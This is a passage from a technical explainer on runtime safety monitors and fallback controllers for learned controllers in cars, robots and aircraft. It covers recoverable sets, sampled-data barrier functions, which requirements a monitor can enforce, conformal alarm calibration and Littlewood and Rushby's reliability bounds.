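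Suppose the slope of the road can add or remove up to 0.5 m/s² of braking, and the brakes deliver between 5 and 6 m/s². In the worst combination, the car brakes at 4.5 m/s² and needs 44.4 metres to stop from 20 m/s. At that speed, the robust recoverable set therefore begins 11.1 metres farther from the truck than the original one. At 33.3 metres from the truck, the car may travel at only 17.3 m/s. These stricter limits apply on every trip, even on level roads with new brakes.

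Some disturbances leave no recoverable set. If the truck can roll back indefinitely, it can eventually reach a stationary car, so a fallback that can only brake cannot guarantee safety at any distance.

A monitor that simulates the fallback during operation has to account for every trajectory the disturbance allows. In this example, the car could stop anywhere between 30.8 and 44.4 metres ahead. Computing the exact set of possible states is usually too slow, so Hobbs and colleagues describe a method that encloses them in a box, using only one simulation of a system with twice as many variables. The box also contains states that can never occur, so the monitor has to allow more room.

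Lin and colleagues tested a neural network that drove a simulated race car and found that effects missing from the model made it hard to satisfy a strict monitor at all times. They therefore let the car violate a long-term condition about reaching the next waypoint at the right speed, as long as a short-term check showed that it could not hit an obstacle or the edge of the track. The fallback acted only when the short-term check failed.

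This reduces interventions, but a guarantee for a limited time does not rule out a later collision. A car 30 metres from the truck at 20 m/s passes a check that covers only the next second, although it can no longer stop in time. The check is enough only if it covers the whole time until the car reaches a known safe state, such as a standstill. In the race car, recovery also depended on an assumption that a safe state was always reachable.

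### Between one check and the next

A computer checks the state at intervals, while the car moves continuously. This did not matter in the proof because the car's margin only shrinks, so a prediction for the end of an interval also covers the rest of it. But a robot turning past a pillar can be clear of it at two successive checks and hit it in between.

A filter can also fail between checks, because it limits how fast the margin shrinks only at the moment of each check, then holds the command until the next one. Suppose the filter constant k is 20 per second, the checks come ten times a second, and the car is travelling at 20 m/s with a margin of one metre. At constant speed, the margin shrinks at 20 metres per second, and k times the margin is also 20, so the filter permits this. A tenth of a second later, the car has covered two metres and the margin is minus one metre. Even with full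 braking from then on, the car hits the truck at 3.5 m/s.

*Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* (Breeden, Garg and Panagou, 2021) restores the guarantee by tightening the inequality to cover the worst change between checks. In one version of the method, k may be at most one divided by the time step, or 10 per second for the car. The filter must also allow for a correction equal to half the time step times the fastest rate at which the shrinking can speed up. For a car that accelerates at no more than 3 m/s², that rate is 4.5 m/s², so the correction is 0.225 metres per second.

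This correction is exactly large enough. Without it, a filter with k at 10 would let a car with three metres to spare accelerate at 3 m/s², and a tenth of a second later the margin would be minus 2.25 centimetres. The correction reduces the car's operating room by the same 2.25 centimetres. This loss grows with the square of the time step, so with checks only once a second it would be 2.25 metres. In the simpler versions that Breeden and colleagues analyse, the loss grows in proportion to the time step.

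*Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) accepts minor violations and proves that a system with small enough errors between checks stays inside a slightly enlarged set. A designer can then move the limit inward by the size of the enlargement. *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays* (2020) instead redefines the recoverable set for a fallback that updates only at intervals.

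### Requirements a monitor can enforce

Even with perfect sensors and brakes, a monitor can enforce only certain kinds of requirement. The basic result comes from computer security, where Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* considered monitors that observe a program step by step and halt it before it breaks a rule. Such a monitor has only the record of the current run so far, and it must reject a bad run after a finite number of steps. It can therefore enforce a rule only if every violation occurs at a definite step and cannot be undone later. Computer scientists call such a rule, for example "never enter this region", a safety property.

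A finite record can confirm "eventually reach the shoulder" if the car arrives, but it can't refute it, because a car that has not arrived could still do so. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, worked out with machine-checked proofs which requirements a finite record can settle. No finite record can confirm or refute "every request eventually gets an answer", because an open request may still get its answer and a future one may not.

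| Requirement | Can a finite record confirm it? | Can a finite record refute it? | Can a monitor enforce it by intervening? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never hit the truck | No | Yes | Yes, by guarding the recoverable set |
| Eventually reach the shoulder | Yes | No | No |
| Answer every request for help eventually | No | No | No |
| Reach the shoulder within six minutes | Yes | Yes | No |

A monitor cannot guarantee a target such as 10⁻⁷ crashes per hour, because the target describes many trips and the monitor has the record of only one. Schneider gives a similar example from security. Whether a program leaks a secret in one run can depend on what it would have done in other runs.

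The six-minute deadline is a safety property, since a violation occurs at a definite moment, but a monitor cannot enforce it. As Schneider observed, a monitor can halt a program but not the passage of time. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues) makes this precise by separating events that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as a clock tick. A requirement is enforceable only if every violation occurs at an event the monitor can prevent. A computer system can therefore enforce "no login for three time units after a failure" by blocking logins, but not "deliver within three time units of a request", because that violation occurs at a clock tick.

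No command can prevent a collision when the car is ten metres from the truck at 20 m/s, just as no command can prevent a clock tick. The recoverable set solves this problem by replacing "never hit the truck" with a stricter rule, "never carry out a command after which the car could not stop". Every violation of the stricter rule begins with a command, which the monitor can block. Designers can treat the six-minute deadline the same way, by having the monitor keep the car off roads where the next shoulder is too far away.

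Schneider's monitors only halt a program, while a fallback controller can also steer. Basin and colleagues mention later models of monitors that insert their own actions. A fallback that can drive a car to the shoulder may well get it there, but only a proof about the fallback, made in advance, can show that it will.

Schneider showed that several halting monitors running together enforce all their rules at once, because stopping a program breaks none of them. An aircraft cannot halt in mid-air, so its monitors must rely on fallback manoeuvres, which may conflict. Hobbs and colleagues describe a design that deals with the most critical threat first. If an aircraft were about to hit the ground and also leave its permitted airspace, it would avoid the ground but might then leave the airspace, even if each monitor's guarantee was valid on its own.

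### When measurements are wrong

A margin can cover a lidar reading that is off by up to two metres. But a sensor fault or an attacker can produce a reading that is wrong by any amount, and no fixed margin covers that. The monitor then has to infer the true value from its other measurements.

Al-Eryani proved when this is possible for an attacker who controls a limited number of measurements. If the monitor intervenes only when the system has really left its monitored envelope, the guarantee holds only if the remaining measurements still determine the quantity that decides safety, though they need not determine the full state. For the car, the margin h is enough, so the monitor does not need the car's position in its lane.

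The monitor needs enough spare measurements to do without twice as many sensors as might be wrong, because the faulty ones are unknown. Three distance sensors can therefore outvote one bad reading, like the three navigation units on an aircraft.

If there are only two sensors and they disagree, the monitor cannot rule out both a collision and a needless stop. If it uses the longer distance, the car may hit the truck. If it always uses the shorter one, it will detect the truck as long as one sensor is right, but anyone who controls a sensor can stop the car at will. A more powerful computer or a better detection program would not help, because the data could be the same whichever sensor is wrong.

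Ordinary measurement noise weakens the result further. If the noise has no upper limit, a monitor can never rule out a wrong reading, so the guarantee holds only up to some probability of error. The result also assumes a limit on the number of wrong sensors, but a single cause can affect several at once. In fog, a camera and a lidar may both miss the truck and outvote a radar that detects it.

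## What can a monitor of the model's inputs and confidence guarantee?

The emergency brake's guarantee depends on a distance reading, so it fails if that reading comes from the same camera network that missed the truck. A separate lidar avoids this problem, but Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* that complex vision tasks often have no straightforward alternative to a neural network. Their example is finding the runway in a camera image during landing. Engineers therefore also monitor the network itself for signs that its output is wrong.

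A monitor of the model's inputs and confidence can have a statistical guarantee, for example that it raises a false alarm in at most 5 per cent of successful runs. This is weaker than a guarantee from physics because it is an average and holds only in conditions like those in which the developer collected the data. To guarantee a similar limit on missed failures, the developer needs recorded failures.

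### Five signs of a wrong output

According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026), guidance from EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, lists three things to monitor: the network's input, its output and its internal representation of the situation. Most monitors check one or more of these for one of five signs.

The first sign is an input far from the training data. A network converts each image into a list of numbers, called features, before producing its answer. The monitor stores the features of the training images and measures the distance from a new image's features to the nearest stored ones. The features of a truck lying on its side might be far from all of those stored. The monitor in the platooning experiment made a similar comparison using pixel values.

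A monitor can also look for disagreement among several networks that were trained from different random starting points and given the same image. If a controller draws its outputs at random, the monitor can instead sample one network several times. Agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because networks trained on the same images may all miss the same truck.

Low reported confidence is the cheapest sign to check. A classifier gives each possible label i a score zᵢ and converts the scores into confidences:

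pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + … + e^(zₘ))

The monitor raises an alarm if the network's largest confidence is too low. But the confidences always add up to one across the labels the network was trained on, so an object of an unknown kind can still get a confident label. Good calibration may not help either. A network that reports 99 per cent confidence for every image and is right 99 per cent of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't distinguish its wrong answers from its right ones. And if the network leaves a truck off the object list, the monitor has no confidence to check for it.

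A monitor can also look for inconsistencies between sensors, such as a lidar return with no matching object, or inconsistencies over time. Dario and colleagues describe a monitor that flags objects whose labels change or that disappear from one image to the next. It would catch a truck that is detected intermittently, but not one that is never detected.

Finally, a developer can record successful and failed runs and train a second network to predict failure from the first network's features. The second network can detect warning signs that nobody anticipated, but it is also learned and has its own error rate. In simulation, the collision predictor built by Zhong and colleagues missed 14 per cent of collisions, down from 21 per cent before their improvements. They attribute all of their system's guarantees to the fixed checks and the fallback, not to the learned risk scores.

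### Calibrating the alarm on recorded runs

All these methods produce a score that should be higher when something is wrong. Conformal calibration uses recorded runs to choose the score at which the alarm goes off.

Suppose a developer records the highest score from each of 99 successful runs and sets the threshold at the 95th smallest of these scores. If there is another successful run under the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among all 100 runs. It exceeds the threshold only if it is one of the five highest, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%.

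In general, if the threshold is the kth smallest of n scores, the chance of a false alarm during a new successful run is at most

(n + 1 − k) / (n + 1)

This argument holds for any distribution of scores, even if the scores are unrelated to failure. A monitor that produced random scores would have the same guarantee, so we can't infer from the guarantee how many failures the monitor detects.

To limit missed failures, the developer has to calibrate the monitor on recorded failures. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) shows how many are needed. Suppose the developer has m recorded failures and sets the alarm threshold low enough to catch them all. The monitor then misses a new, comparable failure only if that failure scores lower than every recorded one, which has a probability of at most 1/(m + 1). Limiting the probability of a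 miss to 5 per cent therefore requires at least 19 recorded failures, and limiting it to 1 per cent requires at least 99.

With few recorded failures, the monitor must raise the alarm much of the time whether or not anything is wrong. Luo and colleagues prove that if a method uses only the ranking of the scores and misses at most a share ε of failures, its false-alarm rate is at least 1 − (m + 1)ε, where m is the number of recorded failures. With nine recorded failures and a 5 per cent limit, the monitor gives false alarms in at least half of all safe situations. They recommend about 30 failures for this limit. On real driving data, their driver-warning system then stayed within its limit on missed dangers and gave few false alarms.

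The conformal limit needs only 19 recorded failures because it is an average over all the sets of failures the developer might have recorded. The 3/n rule would require about 60 detected failures without a miss. If the failures are independent, there is a 38 per cent chance (0.95¹⁹) that a threshold based on 19 of them misses more than 5 per cent of future failures, and a 14 per cent chance that it misses more than 10 per cent. To be 95 per cent confident that the particular threshold it has set misses no more than 5 per cent, the developer needs 59 failures.

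The guarantee also applies to each dangerous situation separately, and Luo and colleagues acknowledge that misses can be correlated. They argue that this matters little to one driver, who will seldom face two such situations, but more to a company with a large fleet. They found little correlation in their driving data, though a fog bank could still make many monitors miss at once.

### Exchangeability

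The ranking argument assumes that the recorded runs and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to occur in any order. This is a weaker condition than independence. Cards dealt from a shuffled pack are exchangeable but not independent, because each card dealt changes the odds for the next.

A change in the environment breaks exchangeability. If the 99 recorded runs all took place in summer and the next is in snow, the new run's score is no longer equally likely to have any rank among the hundred. It may well be the highest even if the car drives perfectly. The opposite error is also possible, because a failing run in snow may score lower than any failure recorded in summer.

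Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, observed this kind of breakdown with simulated robots that had learned to close a box. They set each monitor's threshold at the 95th percentile of 50 successful runs. With familiar boxes, monitors based on distance from the recorded runs raised false alarms in 2 to 5 per cent of successful runs. When the researchers changed the box's size and shape, the robots' success rate fell from 91 to 41 per cent, and the same monitors flagged every successful run.

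Their own monitor, Sentinel, was much less sensitive to the change. At each step the robot plans several movements ahead, so successive plans overlap. Sentinel samples many plans at each step and adds up the differences between the overlapping parts to get a score. A robot that keeps switching between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right gets a high score. With the changed boxes, this consistency check detected 99 per cent of failures and raised false alarms in 7 per cent of successes.

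However, a robot can also do the wrong thing consistently. In tests where most failures were of this kind, the check detected only 44 per cent of failures. Sentinel therefore adds a vision-language model that judges from video whether the robot is making progress. Together, the two methods detected 93 per cent, but the false-alarm rate rose by seven percentage points. The vision-language model used in 2024 took 14 seconds on average to answer, which is acceptable for a stalled robot but not for a car approaching a truck.

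On a real robot pushing a chair, Sentinel detected all ten failures and raised one false alarm in ten successes. Ten detections out of ten are compatible with a miss rate as high as 26 per cent. With only ten successful runs for calibration, even a threshold set at the highest of the ten scores can guarantee only that the false-alarm rate is at most 1 in 11. Agia and colleagues offer no guarantee on missed failures, because that would require recorded failures.

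### Failure detection for general-purpose robots

A vision-language-action model controls a robot directly from camera images and a written instruction. People can give it untested tasks, so its monitor has to work on those too. *SAFE* (2025) introduced a learned failure predictor for such models and compared it with the other kinds of monitor in simulation, using some tasks that were absent from the monitors' training.

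The table below gives the chance, in per cent, that a failed run gets a higher score than a successful one. Guessing would give 50.

| Monitor, on tasks absent from its training | One model, π₀-FAST | Average over all tests |
|---|---|---|
| Reported confidence | 69.4 | 61.6 |
| Disagreement among ten sampled actions | 74.5 | 70.8 |
| Consistency over time | 81.2 | 73.7 |
| Distance from recorded runs | 84.6 | 73.9 |
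| Learned predictor (SAFE) | 84.5 | 77.0 |

The averages are not fully comparable, because reported confidence was available for only two of the four combinations of model and test, and consistency over time for three. Reported confidence does worst in both columns. The learned predictor does only slightly better than the distance monitors, which also had access to failed runs. An ordinary unfamiliar-input detector would not. SAFE adds less than a millisecond of computing time per decision. Sampling ten actions instead of one made the two models tested 1.5 and 2.2 times slower.

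The researchers also recorded 30 successes and 30 failures on each of 13 tasks with a real robot arm, and kept three tasks for testing. A version of SAFE again performed best. But they calibrated the alarm threshold on familiar tasks and tested it on new ones, so the calibration and test runs were not exchangeable and the conformal guarantee did not strictly apply.

*SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) tested SAFE under larger changes, such as new objects, clutter, different lighting and different starting positions. The paper used the F1 score, which is high only if a monitor catches most failures and most of its alarms are real. With one model on a real robot arm, SAFE scored 0.41. An alarm that went off in every run would have scored 0.73, because about 58 per cent of the runs failed. With a second model, SAFE scored 0.75 and the constant alarm 0.77.

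Rajaprakash and colleagues then repeated runs with added objects and reworded instructions, and used these runs for both training and calibration. SAFE's scores rose to 0.54 and 0.81, but the constant alarm still scored higher with the first model. The comparison is a little unfair to SAFE because its scores are averages over nine alarm settings, some of which no operator would choose. Disturbed runs help to the extent that they resemble what the robot later encounters, so a developer still has to guess what will change.

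### A monitor for a walking robot

*Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring* (Feng, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot. A walking controller moves the robot, and a separate balancing controller is the fallback. A network estimates from the robot's posture and motion whether the balancing controller could bring it to a stable stand within three seconds, so the network has in effect learned the recoverable set.

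The monitor also estimates how unfamiliar the state is. A second network learns to copy the first one's estimates on the training data. It copies them poorly on unfamiliar states, so a large difference between the two networks' outputs suggests that the state is unfamiliar. The monitor treats such states as unrecoverable, so the balancing controller takes over if the difference is large or if the first network predicts a fall.

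Feng and colleagues ran 4,096 simulated trials at each level of disturbance, with a healthy walking controller and with one they had degraded by adding sensor noise and blackouts.

| Walking controller | Longest push | Falls without monitor | Falls with monitor | Trials with a takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Healthy | 0.3 s | 12.2% | 8.9% | 20.2% |
| Degraded | None | 35.0% | 10.6% | 93.3% |
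| Degraded | 0.3 s | 47.8% | 20.8% | 94.8% |

With the healthy controller, the monitor predicted every fall, but under the hardest pushes the robot still fell in 8.9 per cent of trials. In these trials the monitor triggered the fallback but the fallback could not save the robot, so better detection alone would not have prevented the falls. With the degraded controller and no pushes, the monitor prevented about 70 per cent of falls, but it took over in 93 per cent of trials, although only 35 per cent would have ended in a fall without it.

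Under the hardest pushes, the robot's torso hit the ground an average of 0.58 seconds after the monitor predicted a fall with high confidence. The monitor makes this prediction at a much higher risk score than the one that triggers the balancing controller. Feng and colleagues suggest using the remaining time to limit the damage, for instance by bracing for impact. Because 0.58 seconds is an average, some falls will leave less time.

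None of these rates has a conformal guarantee, and Feng and colleagues describe the monitor as uncalibrated. They tried it on a real G1 but did not measure fall rates there.

### Alarms when danger is rare

In several of these robot experiments, around half the runs failed. A controller in everyday use should fail far less often, and most of its monitor's alarms will then be false, even if the monitor is very accurate.

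Suppose one decision in 10,000 is dangerous, and the monitor detects 99 per cent of dangerous decisions and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of the others. In a million decisions:

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 99 | 9,999 | 10,098 |
| No alarm | 1 | 989,901 | 989,902 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms, about 1 per cent, are real. At ten decisions a second, the car would have a false alarm every ten seconds on average. The monitor is still informative, because when there is no alarm, the chance that a decision is dangerous falls from one in 10,000 to about one in a million.

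For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,000. A developer can calibrate for that, since harmless decisions are easy to collect, but the higher threshold will usually miss more dangerous ones. Requiring several alarms in a row removes brief false alarms. It does little about a strange-looking but harmless billboard, which may trigger the monitor in every image until the car has passed it. (Whether false alarms cancel the benefit depends on what the car does in response.)

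### Unfamiliar inputs or wrong outputs?

Researchers disagree about whether a monitor should look for unfamiliar inputs. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) argues that a monitor should instead reject wrong outputs. A detector of unfamiliar inputs misses the network's errors on familiar images and raises false alarms when the network is right about unfamiliar ones.

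They also argue that "unfamiliar" has no clear boundary. When they brightened a set of test images in three steps, a network's accuracy fell from 94 per cent to 80, 55 and 38 per cent. A monitor that rejected every image at the first step would discard four correct answers for each wrong one.

To test how well detecting unfamiliar images could catch a network's errors, Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect detector of such images in 54 scenarios. In most of the 18 scenarios with entirely new kinds of object, the detector missed more than 7 per cent of the network's errors, because these occurred on familiar images. It did worse when the unfamiliar images were distorted or deliberately manipulated. They also compared six real monitors, which ranked differently for detecting unfamiliar images than for detecting errors.

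The 7 per cent may greatly understate the problem in everyday use, where new objects are rarer than in such tests. Suppose a network misclassifies 6.3 per cent of familiar images, as the tested network did before the brightening, and every image of a new kind of object. If one image in 100 shows a new kind of object, a million images contain about 62,400 errors on familiar images and 10,000 on images of new objects. A perfect detector of new objects would then miss 86 per cent of the errors.

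A network can make errors even on its training data. Guérin and colleagues' network misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. When they left misclassified images out of one monitor's record of normal inputs, the monitor detected 77 per cent of errors, up from 75 per cent. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) also judges monitors by whether they reject wrong outputs, regardless of how familiar the input is.

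One argument for detecting unfamiliar inputs is that it requires no recorded failures. Another is that a network's measured error rate doesn't predict its performance on inputs unlike those in the test. Feng and colleagues used this approach because a learned monitor may underestimate the risk in states it has no data on. Dario and colleagues, several of whom co-wrote the 2022 critique, now treat the two approaches as complementary and recommend separate monitors for operating conditions, unfamiliar inputs and model errors.

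*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* proposes that the monitor also reject an answer when the network's internal representation lacks the features on which its answers normally depend, even if the image looks normal and the network's confidence is high. This could catch some errors on familiar images, but only if the developer has identified those features correctly.

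Guérin and colleagues have the better argument about how to judge a monitor that decides whether to accept each output. But that judgement relies on labelled test data and stops being valid when conditions change. If the share of unfamiliar inputs rises over several minutes, the car has probably left the conditions in which its developers calibrated the other monitors. It can then slow down or enter a degraded mode, even if no monitor has flagged any output as wrong.

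## How much does a monitor lower the risk?

Suppose the learned controller fails to brake for one obstacle in a thousand, and the monitor and its emergency brake also fail for one in a thousand. As the fog example showed, we can multiply these probabilities to get one joint failure per million obstacles only if the failures are independent. Two programs can fail together even when they share no hardware and different people wrote them.

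### Programs that fail on the same inputs

Knight and Leveson tested this directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities wrote the same program from one specification, without discussing it with one another. The program decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. All 27 versions passed 200 random tests and then ran on a million more.

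Twenty-three of the versions were right in more than 99.9 per cent of tests, and six of those never failed. If all the versions had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed on the same test about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, and in two of those tests eight versions failed.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, each program had to check whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle they form is zero or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot one of the two cases. One of the resulting versions failed 231 times and another 37, and the first version also failed on all 37 of those inputs.

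Knight and Leveson point out that they tested only one small program and their result does not mean redundant programs are useless. Supporters of the technique disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. The agents produced 48 acceptable versions in three programming languages. Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if versions failed independently. Most of the faulty versions went wrong on two conditions about whether three points fit inside a circle. They computed the circle that passes through all three points, although a smaller circle can sometimes contain them.

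Redundancy still helped on average. When Ron and colleagues took the majority answer of every possible group of three versions, the mean number of failures fell from 387 to 131 per million inputs. But one very poor version caused more than half of all the single-version failures, and the other two versions in a group can usually outvote it. The groups with at least one failure averaged about 416, hardly fewer than a typical faulty version on its own, because most of the versions in them contained the same mistake.

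Littlewood and Rushby attribute such results to differences in difficulty between inputs. Some inputs are hard for every design, so if one program fails on a random input, that input is probably harder than average, and the other program is more likely to fail on it too. Strigini adds in *Trustworthy quantitative arguments for the safety of AVs* that engineers usually don't know which situations make each part of a vehicle fail, how much these situations overlap or how often they arise. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't establish independence at the very low failure rates that aircraft require.

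### The chance that the monitor has any fault

Littlewood and Rushby avoid the problem by asking how likely the monitor is to contain any fault that could ever make it miss a dangerous failure, instead of how often it fails. They call a monitor without such a fault "perfect". Nobody could plausibly claim that a network that drives a car is perfect, but a program that only compares a distance with a speed might be.

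A monitor program's perfection does not vary from one situation to the next, so hard situations no longer link the probability that the monitor is imperfect to the probability that the main controller fails. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017) illustrate this with two urns in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*. One urn holds every situation the system could meet, with black balls for those that defeat the main controller. The other holds every program the monitor's developers might have written, with black balls for the imperfect ones. If the share of black balls in each urn is known, a draw from one gives no information about a draw from the other, so the two probabilities can be multiplied.

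Let F be the controller's rate of dangerous failures, and P the probability that the monitor is imperfect. M is the rate of failures from causes that the controller and the monitor share, such as a common sensor, and F leaves these out. The bound then follows in four steps, for a short time t:

1. A failure gets through only if the controller fails and the monitor misses it.
2. A perfect monitor never misses, so the probability of this is at most the probability that the controller fails and the monitor is imperfect.
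3. A fault in the monitor has no bearing on whether the controller fails at this moment. The probability in step 2 is therefore Ft × P.
4. Dividing by t gives a rate of at most F × P, and the shared causes add M.

system failure rate ≤ M + F × P

The bound is conservative because it assumes that an imperfect monitor misses every failure. In the car, P also has to cover the braking controller, since a correct alarm doesn't help if the braking program has a fault.

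With P = 10⁻³ and M = 10⁻⁶ per hour, the bound works out as follows:

| Controller's failure rate F, per hour | F × P | Bound on the system's failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 10⁻⁵ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁷ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |

A controller that fails a hundred times less often lowers the bound only tenfold, because shared causes then make up nine-tenths of it. Improving the monitor as well, by cutting P to 10⁻⁴ in the last row, lowers the bound only slightly, to 1.01 × 10⁻⁶. Halving M instead, for instance by giving the monitor its own power supply, would nearly halve the bound.

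The bound is also an average over all the monitors that the developers might have produced, but every car in a fleet runs the same one. With F at 10⁻², there is a 99.9 per cent chance that the monitor is perfect and the fleet's failure rate is about 10⁻⁶ per hour, and a 0.1 per cent chance that the rate is as high as 10⁻² per hour. Over three million hours of driving, the fleet would have about three failures in the first case and up to 30,000 in the second.

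### Evidence for a small P

Littlewood and Rushby would estimate P mainly from the simplicity of the monitor and from mathematical proof that its code meets its specification. They consider values between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible, but concede that nobody has experience assessing such a probability. Even a correct proof does not reduce P to zero, because the specification may be wrong.

A single failure in testing disproves perfection, but successful tests do little to confirm it. Zhao and colleagues report that, on the most cautious assumptions, even an endless run of successes would not raise an assessor's confidence in perfection, because a program with a tiny failure probability could have the same record. They therefore propose a weaker claim, "quasi-perfection", which allows a failure probability of up to some small value ε. If a reactor's protection system faced 100 demands in its lifetime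 and ε were 10⁻⁴, the system would have about a 99 per cent chance of handling all of them.

For a protection system with two channels, where either one can shut the reactor down, the bound per demand becomes

ε × (1 − P) + (failure probability of the main channel) × P

If the main channel fails on one demand in a thousand and P is 10⁻³, the bound is 10⁻⁶ under perfection and about 10⁻⁴, a hundred times higher, under quasi-perfection with ε at 10⁻⁴. Quasi-perfection is easier to support, but the bound it gives cannot be lower than ε.

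### When F is unknown

For a learned controller, F is the hardest of the three numbers to obtain, because testers see few dangerous failures. Even with no information about F, an assessor who accepts P = 10⁻³ can be 99.9 per cent sure that the system's failure rate is no higher than M. F determines only how bad the other 0.1 per cent would be.

The assessor can also work backwards from a target to the highest acceptable F, which is (target − M)/P. For a target of 10⁻⁵ per hour, this is 9 × 10⁻³, or one failure in 111 hours. By the 3/n rule, about 333 hours without a failure would support this rate, compared with 300,000 hours for a controller with no monitor. No controller can meet the limit of 10⁻⁷ used in the fault-tree example, because M alone is ten times that limit.

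If P is uncertain too, an assessor can use a rule cited by Littlewood and Rushby, "multiply the claims and add the doubts". An assessor who is 95 per cent sure that F is below 9 × 10⁻³ and 90 per cent sure that P is below 10⁻³ can be at least 85 per cent sure that F × P is below 9 × 10⁻⁶. The rule is valid even if the two beliefs are linked, for example when a controller failure makes the assessor doubt the requirements behind both designs.

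Once the cars are in service, the operator can count how often the monitor intervenes, which Strigini suggests as a safety indicator. If it intervenes 20 times in 1,000 hours, using that rate as F gives a bound of 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. This may well be too pessimistic, because the monitor acts at its trigger threshold, when the learned controller might still have braked in time. If the operator replays the recordings in simulation and finds that only five of the 20 would have ended in a crash without the monitor, the estimate of F drops to 5 × 10⁻³ per hour and the bound to 6 × 10⁻⁶ per hour.

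However, the count leaves out every failure that the monitor missed. It is too low whenever the monitor is imperfect, which is the only case where F affects the bound. A monitor that misses half of the controller's failures makes F look half its true size, and one that misses all of them makes the controller look flawless. The operator therefore needs evidence of failures that doesn't depend on the monitor, such as crashes, or near misses found later in another sensor's data. Without it, the operator cannot tell whether a falling intervention rate means the controller has improved or the monitor has stopped detecting its failures.

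### The cost of false alarms

A monitor also adds a risk that the car would not have without it. Littlewood and Rushby include false alarms in the total:

risk per hour ≤ c₁ × (M + F × P) + c₂ × (M₂ + F₂ × P₂)

Here c₁ is the harm from a missed failure and c₂ is the harm from a false alarm. P₂ is the probability that the monitor has a fault that can cause false alarms, F₂ is how often it raises false alarms if it has such a fault, and M₂ is the rate of false alarms from shared mechanisms.

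Suppose every missed failure causes a crash, and one needless emergency stop in a hundred causes a rear-end crash. Let P₂ be 10⁻³, F₂ one per hour and M₂ negligible. False alarms then add 10⁻⁵ crashes per hour. This nearly doubles the risk if F is 10⁻² and raises it about tenfold if F is 10⁻⁴. If the controller failed less than once in 100,000 hours, the monitor would cause more crashes than it prevented.

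A missed failure requires the controller to fail and the monitor to have a fault, while a false alarm requires only a fault in the monitor. Littlewood and Rushby therefore suggest that P₂ may have to be as low as 10⁻⁶ where false alarms are dangerous, although 10⁻³ is good enough for P. P₂ could be higher if tests of the monitor showed that F₂ is small. Guerin, Ferreira and Delmas (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, similarly rate a monitor on the harm it prevents, the harm that remains and the performance lost by using it.

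### Two aircraft with the wrong property monitored

On 8 February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped because the tanks that fed them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. According to Littlewood and Rushby, two computers controlled the pumps that move fuel between tanks, and the one judged healthier was meant to send its commands to the aircraft's data bus. Both had known faults that the rules allowed in flight. The one judged healthier could not send anything to the bus, so its correct commands never reached the pumps.

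A separate unit monitored the fuel levels and could warn of low fuel, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored its warnings unless both control computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably wanted to avoid false alarms, since the control computers had more sensor data. The same mistaken idea of what made a computer "healthy" therefore disabled both the pumping and the warning, so this was a common-cause failure and part of M. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam. Littlewood and Rushby argue that a monitor should have checked how the fuel was distributed among the tanks. Such a monitor could have raised the alarm much earlier in the flight, probably with few false alarms.

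On 12 May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, were trying to recover from a series of stalls. A monitor checked whether the data on an electronic bus were physically plausible, and treated a roll rate above 40 degrees per second as a sign that the bus had failed. The aircraft was actually rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered an automatic reset of the bus, and the main instrument displays went blank for a while when the pilots needed them for the recovery.

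The A300's monitor did what its designers had specified, so it could have been perfect in Littlewood and Rushby's sense. The fault was in the property it checked, because an implausible reading is a poor sign of a failed bus when the aircraft is out of control. Littlewood and Rushby point out that a property can match the event it is meant to detect well in some situations and badly in others, so engineers have to describe the match with a failure probability, which P does not include.

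To extend the bound to allow for this, suppose the monitored property reveals 99 per cent of the controller's dangerous failures. Even a perfect monitor would miss the other 1 per cent, which adds 0.01 × F to the failure rate. With F at 10⁻², the bound rises from 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, so failures that the property doesn't reveal contribute about ten times as much to the bound as faults in the monitor's code.

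### Learned controllers and learned monitors

Littlewood and Rushby had conventional software in mind. Their bound still holds for a learned controller, because the derivation assumes nothing about how the controller works, but M and P can be much larger.

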